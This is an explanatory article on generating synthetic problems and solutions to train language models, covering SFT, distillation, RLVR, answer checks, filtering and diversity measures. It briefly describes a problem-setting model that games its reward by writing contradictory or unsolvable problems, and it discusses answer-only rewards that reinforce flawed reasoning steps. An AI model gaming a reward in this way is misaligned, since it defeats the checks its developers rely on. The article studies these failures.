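# Synthetic Reasoning Data for Language Models of Different Sizes, and Whether Better Solving Brings Better Error Detection

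## Solving problems, checking solutions, and training on generated data

Synthetic reasoning data consists of problems and worked solutions generated by a computer program or a language model. Developers use it to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most of it covers mathematics and programming, because in those fields a computer can often check whether an answer is right.

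Training usually aims to produce a model that solves more problems, but many people also want one that notices mistakes in solutions it did not write. Mathematics tutors need that skill, and so do people who supervise AI systems whose work is too long or too hard to check by hand. Solving and checking often go together in people, but it is possible to be good at one and not the other, as a small trigonometry problem shows.

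### A correct answer with a wrong step

The problem is "Compute tan 315°." The tangent of an angle is its sine divided by its cosine. An angle of 315° is 45° short of a full turn, so it lies in the fourth quadrant, where the cosine is positive and the sine is negative. The sine is therefore −√2/2, the cosine is √2/2, and the tangent is −1.

One model's solution starts sensibly, with 45° as the reference angle, but then includes the false claim that in the fourth quadrant "the sine is positive and the cosine is negative". The final answer, −1, is still correct because the two sign errors cancel when √2/2 is divided by −√2/2. If the problem had asked for sin 315°, the same error would have given √2/2, which is wrong.

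The solution comes from *ProcessBench*, by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), a set of 3,400 solutions in which human experts marked the earliest wrong step. Here they marked the third step, the sign claim. A check of the final answer passes the solution because −1 matches the reference answer, but a check of the steps has to reject it.

Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026) discuss this case in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* and treat solving and assessing as separate tasks. In the solving task, the model receives only the problem and must produce an answer. In the assessing task, it receives the problem with a finished solution and must name the earliest wrong step or state that there is none. A model that assesses solutions is called a critic. Some critics have the easier task of judging only whether the whole solution is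 correct. For the tangent solution, even that judgment depends on what counts as a correct solution, because its answer is right but its argument is flawed.

Many errors do change the final answer. Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026) includes a sample solution to another trigonometry problem, in which the model has to add three squared cotangents. The model lists them as roughly 7.547, 1.420 and 0.031, gives the total as 8, and ends with 11. The three numbers add up to about 9, and the right answer is 12. Checking the final answer is enough to catch this error.

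*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) sorts 24 solutions that had a correct answer but a reasoning error by the effect of the error. Eight errors were in an exploratory branch or the model repaired them before concluding. Seven were in side remarks, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips that didn't affect the requested conclusion. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their own answer. I think the tangent solution belongs with those two, or close to them, because the signs determine whether the answer is −1 or 1. The sample is small, and the sorting depends on how strictly one treats errors that the model later repaired. Still, the results suggest that solutions with a correct answer and a wrong step range from those with a harmless slip to those that are right by luck.

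### Traces, model size and three ways of training

A trace is the written chain of reasoning steps that leads to an answer. It takes a few lines for tan 315°, but for a hard problem it can run to thousands of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Developers now train many models to reason at length before they answer, and the traces of these models contain false starts, changes of plan and corrections. This makes it harder to say what counts as an error. The instructions to graders in *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) do not count "1+1=3 wait, 1+1=2" as an error. They use the term "miracle steps" for a solution that contains invalid steps and then suddenly arrives at the correct answer. The tangent solution is a milder case, since −1 does follow from its false premise.

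A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts and that the model's behaviour depends on. The count often appears in the name, as in Qwen3.5-2B, a model from Alibaba's Qwen family with about two billion parameters. Some large models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. Kimi K2, for instance, has a trillion parameters and activates 32 billion at a time. The total determines how much memory the model needs, and the active count determines how much computation each token requires, so a comparison by size can come out differently depending on which count is used. "Small" has no fixed meaning, but it usually refers to models with a few billion to a dozen or so billion parameters.

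Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to train on traces. The developers show the model a problem followed by a finished trace and adjust the parameters so that the model gives each token of that trace a higher probability. The quantity they minimise is

−[log p(u₁) + log p(u₂) + … + log p(uₙ)],

where p(uⱼ) is the probability that the model assigns to the j-th token, given the problem and all the tokens before it. Nothing in this sum refers to truth. If the tangent solution sits in the training set, SFT makes the false claim about the fourth quadrant more probable along with everything else in the trace.

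Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually stronger and often larger. In its most common form, distillation is SFT on traces that the teacher wrote. For example, in *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) generated almost 6,000 questions with checkable answers from older mathematics papers, had Qwen3.6-35B answer them, and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B on the responses.

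There is an older and stricter form, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces in some detail. Instead of copying the teacher's chosen token, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, and so picks up which alternatives the teacher thought nearly as good. Both forms share a weakness. The student practises on text that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, and one odd token can take it somewhere that no training example covered. On-policy distillation is the repair. The student writes the trace, and the teacher scores each token by the difference

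log (teacher's probability) − log (student's probability).

If a student model writes that the sine is positive in the fourth quadrant, a teacher model that gets the signs right gives the word "positive" a low probability. The score at that word is then negative, even though the trace goes on to reach −1. A teacher that makes the same error would not penalize the word. Distillation can therefore spread the error or correct it, depending on whether the teacher gets the signs right and which of the two models writes the trace.

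Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no teacher. *Tulu 3* (2024), which Lambert co-wrote, introduced the term. Earlier reinforcement learning for chatbots relied on a reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer. RLVR replaces it with a verification function, a short program that returns 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. The model writes several attempts at a problem, the program scores them, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. Lambert gives the example of summing the primes below 20. The model puts its final answer in a marked box, a text search extracts it, and the reward is 1 if the answer is 77, however the model reached it.

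A common version of RLVR weights each attempt by its reward minus the average reward of its group. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25, before any rescaling. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Many developers therefore keep only the problems that their starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. A survey for statisticians that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), notes that the reward in RLVR contains little noise but that a positive signal may be rare on hard problems. It adds that the model has to produce a success before training can reinforce it.

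The tangent solution earns a reward of 1, the same as a flawless one, so training reinforces the false claim along with the rest of the solution. RLVR can still correct the error, because a model that has the signs backwards will get both sin 315° and cos 315° wrong and lose reward there. But this happens only on problems where the error changes the answer, and how many of those the model sees depends on the training data.

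### Why developers generate the data

Little of the text on the internet consists of problems with complete, correct reasoning. For the training experiments in *Advancing Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), Chen, Liu and colleagues assembled 48.3 billion tokens of general text, 13.7 billion of mathematical text, and 7.2 billion of problems with solutions. They then used those problems to generate 30.5 billion tokens of synthetic data, about four times the amount in the original problems and solutions.

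Generated text is also cheap. Lambert estimates that a single piece of human preference data, a person's judgement about which answer is better, costs a dollar or more, while the same judgement from a model costs less than a cent. The gap is presumably wider for full solutions to competition problems, which take a skilled person much longer to produce than a judgement. Lambert thinks that, for SFT data, traces from stronger models are now better than what most human writers can supply at scale, except on some of the hardest problems.

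The datasets have grown accordingly. Stanford's Alpaca, an early synthetic set from 2023, had 52,000 examples and around 10 million tokens. OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, has more than a million examples and around 10 billion tokens. The average example grew from roughly 200 tokens to several thousand, so longer traces account for even more of the increase in tokens than extra problems do.

Automatic checking makes it reasonable to train on text that nobody has read. A program can compare a model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run the model's code against test cases. A developer can then have a model write many traces and discard those with wrong results. But the program checks only the final result, so the tangent solution would pass the filter and go into the training set as a good example.

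### The tests of solving

Three sets of problems come up again and again in research on this subject, and all three normally score only the final answer.

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems from OpenAI, each needing two to eight steps of arithmetic. It is largely solved, with a top score of 99.7% listed in *math benchmarks* on the leaderboard site CodeSOTA.

MATH contains competition problems in subjects such as algebra, probability and geometry, and researchers often use a sample of 500 of them. The benchmark is largely solved, and Vals AI stopped running its version on new models after the best score reached 96.4%. The problems have been public for years, and Vals AI notes that some models may have seen them in training.

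AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students. Each exam has 15 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so scoring is simple. The code for the UK AI Security Institute's *AIME 2026* test strips the formatting from the model's answer and compares it with the correct number. The median contestant has historically answered four to six questions correctly. In April 2026 the best model in Vals AI's *AIME* (2026) averaged 98.1%, and the company has retired this test too.

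These tests are no longer very informative about the strongest models. Dekoninck and colleagues, who run the MathArena evaluations, have replaced competition problems with questions from recent research papers, on which the leading model now scores about 81%. They still consider the older tests useful for evaluating smaller models and measuring the effects of new training methods, which is how research on synthetic data uses them. Small models can still improve a lot on these tests. In *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026), six models with 7 to 16 billion parameters scored 0.0% on both the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. EngGPT2, with 16 billion parameters, scored above zero on both exams and 86.3% on GSM8K.

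Model size only partly explains such scores. On Vals AI's 500 MATH problems, Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 44.4% with 8 billion parameters, 65.0% with 70 billion and 71.4% with 405 billion. OpenAI's GPT OSS 20B, a reasoning model with about a twentieth as many parameters as the largest Llama, scored 94.2%. Training evidently made a great difference, although a leaderboard cannot show which part of the training was responsible.

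A year's two AIME papers contain 30 questions, so each question is worth more than three percentage points. A gain of two or three points from a single run on one year's papers could easily be noise. Vals AI ran each model eight times on 60 questions to get more stable averages.

### Two questions

How much a model gains from synthetic reasoning data depends partly on its size, even when a 2-billion-parameter student and a 70-billion-parameter student receive the same traces. Under RLVR, the larger student learns nothing from a problem it always solves, while the smaller one may solve that problem half the time and learn a good deal. On a much harder problem, the larger student learns more because the smaller one rarely or never solves it. Under SFT it is less obvious which student should gain more, since the smaller one has more to learn but less capacity to hold it.

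Better problem solving may not bring better error detection. Suppose that after training a model computes tan 315° correctly every time, and it is then given the solution with the signs reversed and asked for the first wrong step. The model may well have learned the correct signs, and so have the fact it needs to identify the error. But the solution still ends with the correct answer, −1, which could lead the model to accept all of it. If training rewarded only final answers, the model never had to check intermediate steps such as the third one.

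## How reasoning problems and solutions are generated

Developers usually start with seed material, such as a set of school problems or a list of names, and use a program or a model to turn it into new problems. They then generate candidate solutions and check the final answers. Filters remove items that fail the check or look too easy, too hard or too strange, and the rest become the training set. For SFT, each item needs a full trace, while for RLVR a problem and its correct answer are enough.

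A mistake made at an early stage can go uncorrected through all the later stages. For example, if a question has two readings and the answer key follows one of them, RLVR gives no reward to a student model that follows the other.

### Seed material

The seeds limit what the new problems can be about. The program in *LogiNumSynth* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) needs only lists of 7,944 personal names, 1,366 attributes and 976 relationships. Most pipelines for mathematics start from problems that people wrote. *Synthesis by Design* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, about 7,500 problems each, because both include full worked solutions.

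In *Agentic Qwen*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen student models to use tools such as web search and a code interpreter. After each round of RLVR, they collected the problems the student still got wrong and used them as seeds for new data. This directs new data to the student's weaknesses, but it cannot distinguish hard problems from those with wrong reference answers, because the student fails both.

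Seeds can also be too similar to each other or to the test problems. Problems generated from GSM8K resemble GSM8K, so a gain on the GSM8K test is weaker evidence of better general reasoning than a gain on an unrelated test.

### Problems from rules and templates

A program can invent a small world and generate questions about it. Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, trained models on questions from PhantomWiki, a generator that makes up 25 people at a time and writes an encyclopedia-style article about each one. A grammar then assembles questions such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person who likes birdwatching?" To answer, a model has to find everyone who likes birdwatching, then their friends, then the friends' nephews. Researchers call this multi-hop reasoning, and the study's questions needed one to nine hops. The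 program can look up every answer because it invented the people. An ordinary computer can generate any number of these questions.

LogiNumSynth adds arithmetic and works backwards from the question, which always asks for the value of one attribute for one person. It invents a rule that would yield that value, then either supplies the facts the rule needs or invents further rules that would yield them, until the chain is as long as the developer asked for. Suppose, following the form of a rule in Liu and colleagues' paper, that if one person visits another, the second person's kindness is three times the first person's coldness, minus 9. If Dave visits Anne and his coldness is 4, Anne's kindness is 3 × 4 − 9 = 3.

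After adding each fact or rule, the program checks whether any attribute now has two different values and, if so, discards the addition. It then runs the rules forward to compute the answer, recording every step. It adds irrelevant facts and rules as distractions, turns everything into sentences with templates (222 for attribute facts alone), and has a language model smooth the wording.

The smoothing step is the most likely to introduce errors. The program computes the answer before the model rephrases the text, so a careless rewording of "three times A's value, minus 9" could leave a problem that no longer matches its answer. The worlds are also odd, because visiting somebody changes their kindness. Liu and colleagues list this oddness as a limitation, though it stops a model from answering from general knowledge.

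Because the program records the correct steps, a model can be scored on its steps as well as its answer. On the easiest of Liu and colleagues' test sets, Qwen3-1.7B answered 76.8% of problems correctly, but its average score for matching the recorded steps was only 13.0%. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, since another model had to extract the steps from the text, but some comes from right answers reached through wrong steps. For example, when the last step takes the larger of two values, an error in the smaller one can leave the answer unchanged. The tangent solution with two cancelling sign errors is another example.

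### Rewriting existing problems

Xu and colleagues also use a program to compute the answer, but a language model writes the problem. In their method, structural guidance, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet first translates a worked solution into Python code, with one line per reasoning step. For example, one GSM8K problem concerns a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre. The code sets blue to 2, white to blue divided by 2, and the total to their sum, 3.

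The method then picks one variable, changes it, and uses the changed value in every later line. For GSM8K, it adds, subtracts or multiplies by a random number. Xu and colleagues left out division because it tends to produce quantities like 0.3 persons. For MATH, where the operations are more varied, the model decides what to add. Running the new code gives the new answer. The model then writes a question to fit, given the code and all its intermediate results. Xu and colleagues regard this step as translation, not reasoning, and argue that a model can therefore write problems that it could not solve.

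Several rounds of this turned the robe into a ceremonial one, five times larger, nine times more intricate and six times more elaborate, with 162 extra bolts for a surge in attendance and 810 more for banners. The question is how many more bolts this takes than the original estimate of 18, and the code gives 1,764. OpenAI's GPT-4o got this answer, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 5,814 when it had to solve the problem, because it applied all the multiplications to the 18. Xu and colleagues present this as a problem too hard for the model that generated it. The arithmetic in the code is right, but the question may be poorly written. It never explains where the 18 comes from, and a robe that is nine times more intricate needn't use nine times the fabric.

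Longer problems are not always deeper. From "If 5x − 3 = 12, what is the value of 5x + 3?" the method produced a question about (5x + 3)⁵ − (5x − 3)⁵ + (5x)⁵. The answer is 18⁵ − 12⁵ + 15⁵ = 2,400,111. GPT-4o produced gibberish and answered 0, but a person with a calculator could solve it using only the ideas the original required.

Lyu and colleagues gave the rewriting model more freedom. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model than the student, takes each problem that the student failed and makes it harder by changing values, adding constraints or introducing another concept. It also moves some problems into other fields. For example, a geometry question might become a measurement task in physics. The new problems can differ from their seeds much more than an edited program differs from its original. But no program gives the answer to a new problem, so a model has to solve it, and the model's mistakes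 can enter the training set.

### Training a model to set problems

A developer can also train the model that writes the problems. In the simplest version, this model (the setter) earns more reward the more often another model (the solver) fails to solve its problems. This soon fails because the setter can earn the top reward by writing contradictory or incomplete problems, which no solver can solve.

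Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, add a third party. The setter has to write a reference solution along with its problem, and a verifier accepts or rejects the pair. The setter's reward is

V × (1 − a),

where V is 1 if the verifier accepts the pair and 0 if it does not, and a is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. An accepted problem that the solver gets right one time in four earns 0.75. A broken problem earns nothing, however badly the solver does on it.

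Integration suits this arrangement because the reverse operation is so much easier. From the seed function x − arctan x, the setter produced the problem

∫ (2x·arctan x − x²) / (1 + x²)² dx.

The solution is (x − arctan x)/(1 + x²), which is the seed divided by 1 + x². Finding it from the integral takes some insight, but SymPy, a symbolic algebra program, checks it mechanically by differentiating it and comparing the result with the integrand.

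Most mathematical problems can't be checked this cleanly. For general problems, Lai and colleagues use fixed rules to reject malformed items and copies of the seed, then ask a language model to judge whether the problem makes sense and the answer is correct. Their method turned a seed about the number of divisors of 6! into a question about how many divisors of 10! are perfect squares. The new question is harder because the solver also has to consider which exponents in the prime factorisation are even.

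The setter's problems became valid more often before they became harder. In the integration experiment, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model served as both setter and solver. At the start, 30.6% of the setter's problems were valid. After 50 training steps, 65.2% were valid, and the solver's success rate on the valid problems had risen slightly to 42.0%. By step 200, 75.5% were valid, and the solver succeeded on only 17.6% of those. About a quarter of the setter's problems were still invalid at the end of training, so the verifier is still needed as a filter.

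### Candidate solutions and the answer check

This stage takes a problem and produces one or more solutions, along with a decision about which final answer to trust. The available checks vary widely in how much they can guarantee.

The safest method is to determine the answer before writing the question, as PhantomWiki and LogiNumSynth do. The answer can then be wrong only if the generator has a bug or the wording doesn't match the underlying facts.

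Xu and colleagues use code execution as a check at two points. They first run the code translated from the original solution and compare its result with the known answer, which catches faulty translations. Later they run the altered code and drop cases in which a positive quantity has turned negative or a whole number has become a fraction. But the altered problem has no known answer to compare with. Running the code shows that it outputs 1,764 for the ceremonial robe problem, but not whether 1,764 is the correct answer to the question as worded. SymPy's check on integrals is stronger because the problem is itself a formula, so no wording has to be translated into code.

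When neither method is available, developers often rely on agreement between solutions. Lyu and colleagues have Qwen3-235B solve each of its rewritten problems three times and keep the problem only if all three final answers match. This method takes little compute and needs no answer key, but simple arithmetic shows that it has two faults.

Keeping only the problems that the model solves on all three attempts tends to discard hard problems, which would teach a strong student the most. If the model reaches the right answer with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, all three are right with probability p³. That is 73% when p is 0.9, 12.5% when p is 0.5 and under 1% when p is 0.2.

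The agreement filter also keeps wrong answers that several solutions share, which are more common than they would be if errors were random because models tend to repeat the same mistake. A model that treats sine as positive in the fourth quadrant will compute sin 315° as √2/2 three times, and the filter will accept it. If a model gives the same wrong answer to an easily misread problem 60% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time, all three solutions will give that wrong answer with probability 0.216 and the right one with probability 0.027. If the problem passes the filter, the odds are eight to one that its answer is wrong.

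Lai and colleagues' comparison with R-Zero, an earlier setter-and-solver method, illustrates the first fault. R-Zero takes its reference answer from the consensus among the solver's own attempts, so it cannot have a correct reference for a problem that every attempt gets wrong. Lai and colleagues use an independent verifier, so their method can keep such problems. Valid integrals that the solver never solved made up 4.6% of its candidates in the first round, 7.0% in the second and 8.7% in the third. The four-billion-parameter solver initially scored 28.8% on a set of competition integrals. It reached 51.0% after three rounds with the verifier, 30.5% after three rounds of R-Zero, and 38.8% with ordinary RLVR. R-Zero and Lai and colleagues' method differ in several ways, so consensus may not account for the whole gap, but R-Zero did worse than ordinary RLVR, which suggests that bad answer keys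 did some harm.

A trace with a wrong step can still pass any of these checks, as the tangent solution would. LogiNumSynth and structural guidance partly avoid this problem because the program also computes the intermediate results.

### Filtering and what survives it

In Xu and colleagues' pipeline, problems went through code checks, then a review by the model that wrote them, and then a review by GPT-4o, which is from a different model family. GPT-4o's review removed about 42% of the generated MATH items and 21% of the GSM8K items. At the end of the process, 35.4% of the MATH samples and 51.4% of the GSM8K samples remained.

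These are not error rates, because the judge often rejected problems whose calculations were sound but in which somebody had an absurd workload or ate an absurd amount of food. Some faulty problems also got through. Two human annotators examined 60 problems that the same process had made for a benchmark and found nearly 90% of them valid. The rest, about one in ten, were unclear, incomplete or mismatched with their answers, though a sample of 60 gives only a rough estimate.

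Xu and colleagues also tried putting the rejected items back. With the filtered set of 39,000 items, Llama-3-8B scored 19.7% on MATH and 71.3% on GSM8K. With about 100,000 items, including the rejected ones, it scored 22.7% on MATH and 70.5% on GSM8K, and Mistral-7B's scores moved in the same directions. The larger set had more than twice as many examples, so this can't show that the rejected items were good, but it does suggest that the filter was discarding useful material.

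Data that passes the filter may not help the model. About a third of the 39,000 items were original problems with their solutions turned into code, and the rest were new. After SFT on the whole set, Qwen2-7B rose from 67.6% to 78.0% on GSM8K but fell from 46.2% to 39.7% on MATH. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to forgetting, because the model went from a right answer to a wrong one on about 9.1% of all the MATH problems, and its answers became shorter and drew less on what it knew.

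### When the student solves none of the problems

For RLVR, even a correct problem is useless if the student's attempts all fail or all succeed. In *MagicBeanStalk* (October 2026), Lu, Kumar and colleagues pooled about 78,000 public mathematics problems and had gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, attempt each one eight times. The model had mixed results on only 12.2% of the problems. It failed every attempt on 6.3% and solved the remaining four-fifths every time.

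A developer who keeps only the 12.2% loses the problems that the model never solves, which are the best record of what it cannot do. Some of these problems are easier than they look. On a more difficult subset, raising the limit on response length from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens cut the share of problems the model never solved from 33.1% to 10.6%, so in many cases the model had failed because it reached the limit.

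Lu and colleagues use the unsolved problems as seeds, in a method that takes each problem apart and builds new ones from the pieces:

1. Several strong teachers attempt the problem until one of them reaches the known answer. Using several helps, because with one attempt each the best single teacher solved only 59 of 98 hard problems.
2. A teacher splits the problem into two or three easier subproblems, with solutions.
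3. Weaker models see the solved subproblems and try the original again. If none of them improves, the teacher has to propose another split. In one test, 22 splits were mathematically valid and only 6 of them helped.
4. The teacher splits the subproblems in the same way, down to at most three levels.
5. At the bottom level the teacher writes harder variants of the simplest pieces. It then combines these upwards into a new problem, following the way the original pieces fitted together.
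6. The new problem enters the training set only if gpt-oss-120b solves it in at least one and at most seven of eight attempts, and at least one correct attempt finishes within the length limit.

The idea is that the model often lacks only one ingredient. On the 98 hard problems, gpt-oss-120b had no successes. After seeing one easier subproblem with its solution, it solved 78 of them at least once, and its average accuracy was 46.9%. A little of that is luck, since in a separate group of about 1,250 problems with no initial successes, the model solved 9.5% at least once in a new set of attempts without help.

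The recursive method produced at least one usable problem for 74.7% of those 1,250 seeds. Directly prompting a teacher for variations on the hard problem did so for 43.8%, and the variations were often shallow. Because the recursive method uses far more computation per seed, Lu and colleagues ran a control on 64 seeds in which direct prompting got a slightly larger token budget than the recursive method. Direct prompting produced a problem that was new, kept the seed's reasoning and had the right difficulty on 13 of the 64 seeds, compared with 28 for the recursive method.

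The new problems aren't all correct. When three frontier models reviewed 150 of them, all three rejected the answer for 8.0% of the problems, and a majority confirmed it for 80.0%. Lu and colleagues put more weight on the 8.0%, arguing that a model may fail to confirm a correct answer to a hard problem.

RLVR on the new data raised gpt-oss-120b's average on eight mathematics benchmarks from 61.2% to 69.8%. Training on the whole original pool raised it to 62.3%, and training on the best filtered part of the pool raised it to 67.0%, so filtering alone accounts for much of the gain. These tests allowed 16,000 tokens per answer. With 32,000 tokens, the model scored 75.9% before this training and 77.4% after it, which suggests that much of what it learned was to finish sooner. On 47 harder competition problems, the gain at the longer limit was larger, from 16.2% to 27.1%.

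### Invented facts and real questions

A training set is only worth making if what a student learns from it carries over to problems people care about. Rule-generated data is the hardest test of this because its people and facts are made up. Kabra and colleagues trained small models with RLVR on 10,000 questions from PhantomWiki, and in separate runs on generated arithmetic word problems, family-tree puzzles and puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. They then tested the models on five benchmarks of multi-hop questions, most of them built from Wikipedia, with the relevant passages supplied in the prompt. They scored answers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it includes.

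Scores rose on all five benchmarks. After PhantomWiki training, the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored 56% to 131% higher than before, though its starting scores were low, at 0.36 on HotpotQA, which has two-hop questions, and 0.14 on MuSiQue, which has questions of up to four hops. None of the invented facts could have helped, so the models must have learned something more general. Kabra and colleagues think it is the skill of combining facts across steps. Models also improved on new invented worlds with longer chains of hops than those in training, which is consistent with this explanation.

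A more mundane explanation for the gains is that training taught the models to put the answer in the right format. Kabra and colleagues tested this by rewarding format alone. This raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's HotpotQA score from 0.02 to 0.43, so format explains much of that model's gain. The same training raised Qwen3-0.6B's score only from 0.36 to 0.38, so most of its gain must come from something else.

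Two larger models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, improved less consistently. They started with higher scores, but limited memory also forced the researchers to train them with fewer attempts per question, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Where real questions were available, they remained better training material than invented ones. The largest gains on HotpotQA came from its own training questions.

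The training method mattered as much as the data. The arithmetic problems come with correct worked solutions, so Kabra and colleagues could also use them for SFT. This raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 14% to 77% on new problems of the same kind, while its HotpotQA score slipped from 0.59 to 0.58. RLVR on the same problems raised the two scores to 85% and 0.67. Liu and colleagues found that SFT on LogiNumSynth data transferred somewhat better. The same model gained an average of 4.9 points over four tests of formal logic, but only 0.7 over six tests of mathematics. The logic tests most resemble LogiNumSynth, whose problems state facts and rules, so both studies are consistent with SFT on generated traces helping mainly on problems similar to the training data.

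Kabra and colleagues also examined the traces, using the benchmark questions that come with correct answers to their intermediate steps. As RLVR went on, Qwen3-0.6B's traces contained more and more of these intermediate answers, although the reward depended only on the final answer. The effect was weaker in the larger models on one of the two benchmarks where they measured it.

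## How diversity and correctness of the data affect reasoning

Developers who can generate more data than they can train on must choose what to keep. Most want diverse and correct data, but "diverse" and "correct" each cover several properties, and experiments on one property often provide little evidence about another.

Diversity can refer to tasks, problems or solutions. Task diversity is variety in the types of task, such as mathematics, timetabling and finding routes through a grid. Problem diversity is variety within one type. For example, finding tan 315° and finding tan 225° are almost the same problem, but a question about the divisors of 10! needs different ideas. Path diversity is variety among the solutions to a single problem. For example, tan 315° can be found by dividing its sine by its cosine, or by subtracting a full turn to get tan(−45°) = −tan 45° = −1.

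### More types of task

He, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *RESYN*, varied task diversity while keeping the amount of data fixed. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write small Python programs, called environments, that each generate problems of one type at five levels of difficulty and check the answers. In one environment, the problem is to find the path with the smallest sum from the top left corner of a square grid of numbers to the bottom right, moving only right or down. If the rows are 2 7 3 1, 5 1 8 4, 3 6 2 9 and 1 4 7 2, that path goes down the left side and along the bottom, and its sum is 24. Claude wrote eight environments for each of about 100 keywords, and 418 environments passed the filters.

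To measure task diversity, He and colleagues sampled 1,000 problems from a dataset and had a model describe the reasoning that each one requires. They converted each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and grouped the descriptions that lay close to each other. If pᵢ is the share of problems in group i, the diversity is the entropy

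H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

The entropy is 0 if all the problems fall into one group and 2 if they divide evenly among four. The new dataset scored higher than SynLogic, an earlier set of 35 hand-written tasks, whichever cutoff He and colleagues used to separate the groups. They report a gap of 8 to 15 points, which can't be on the formula's scale because 1,000 problems have an entropy of at most about 10. The direction of the difference is probably more reliable than its size.

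For the main comparison, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RLVR on three datasets of about 16,000 problems each, and tested it on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks in logic and common-sense reasoning. The model scored 65.9% before training. After training, it scored 75.2% with 400 environments of 40 problems each, 69.9% with 100 environments of 160 problems each, and 71.2% with 25 environments of 640 problems each.

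Using 400 environments clearly helped, but going from 25 to 100 did not, so the benefit doesn't grow steadily. Because He and colleagues drew the environments at random, some of the difference may come from which ones were in the smaller sets. Some of the keywords came from a model that had seen one problem from each BIG-Bench Hard task, so a larger set was more likely to include something close to each test task. Training on the full dataset raised the GSM8K score from 82.3% to 91.4%, although He and colleagues had not designed the data for mathematics. That is better evidence of a general gain, but they didn't repeat the three-way comparison on GSM8K.

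### Measuring variety among problems by their gradients

A developer can measure problem diversity by having a model label the skills each problem needs and counting the distinct labels, or by comparing embeddings of the problem texts. Embeddings can overstate diversity, because a problem about a bakery and one about a spaceship look different even if both require the same subtraction.

Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, instead compare the effects that different examples would have on a model's parameters. Their measure, G-Vendi, works as follows:

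1. Take a small model that is already trained (they use Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct). For each problem x with its solution y, compute the gradient of the SFT loss, −log P(y | x). The gradient has one number for each parameter of the model, which gives the rate at which the loss changes when that parameter changes.
2. Divide the gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts:
 g(x, y) = −∇log P(y | x) / ‖∇log P(y | x)‖.
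3. Compress each gradient from about half a billion numbers to 1,024 by multiplying it by a random matrix of +1s and −1s. This roughly preserves the similarities between gradients.
4. For a dataset of n examples, build a table K whose entry in row i and column j is gᵢ · gⱼ / n. Find its eigenvalues λᵢ, which add up to 1 and describe how the gradients are spread over independent directions. Then compute
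 G-Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

The score is roughly the number of different gradient directions in the data. Two examples with identical gradients have eigenvalues 1 and 0, so the score is 1. If their gradients are at right angles, the eigenvalues are ½ and ½, and the score is 2. If the gradients have a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is about 1.38.

Gradients are useful because training on one example lowers the loss on another by an amount roughly proportional to the dot product of their gradients. A developer who doesn't know which problems the student will face can therefore try to cover many gradient directions, hoping some will help.

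To test G-Vendi, Jung and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct generate 1.5 million mathematics problems with solutions, using problems from GSM8K and MATH as seed examples. They drew subsets of 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 items with varying diversity, trained Llama-3.2-1B on each subset, and tested the resulting models on seven benchmarks that had not served as seeds. Among the subsets of 100,000, G-Vendi and test performance had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order. The correlation was 0.81 when diversity was measured with skill labels and 0.75 with embeddings. A diverse subset of 10,000 often beat a less diverse subset of 100,000. On the GSM8K and MATH test sets, which resemble the seeds, the amount of data mattered more.

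In a second experiment, Jung and colleagues generated two datasets of 100,000 problems by prompting a model with example problems and a persona, a short description of an invented person. The first used 10,000 seed problems and 100 personas, so the mathematics varied a lot and the settings varied little. The second used 100 seed problems and 10,000 personas. Students trained on 50,000 examples scored 63.5 with the first dataset and 42.1 with the second, on a scale where 100 matches a student trained on the whole pool of 1.5 million. G-Vendi ranked the two datasets correctly, but the embedding measure reversed the order.

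The same idea can guide generation. Prismatic Synthesis starts with a pool of 94,000 mathematics problems and groups them by gradient. A model writes new problems based on random ones from the pool, and the method keeps only the new problems that fall into the sparser groups, then repeats the process. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote the traces, and Jung and colleagues kept a problem if at least two of its three answers agreed. This produced a million examples without a human answer key.

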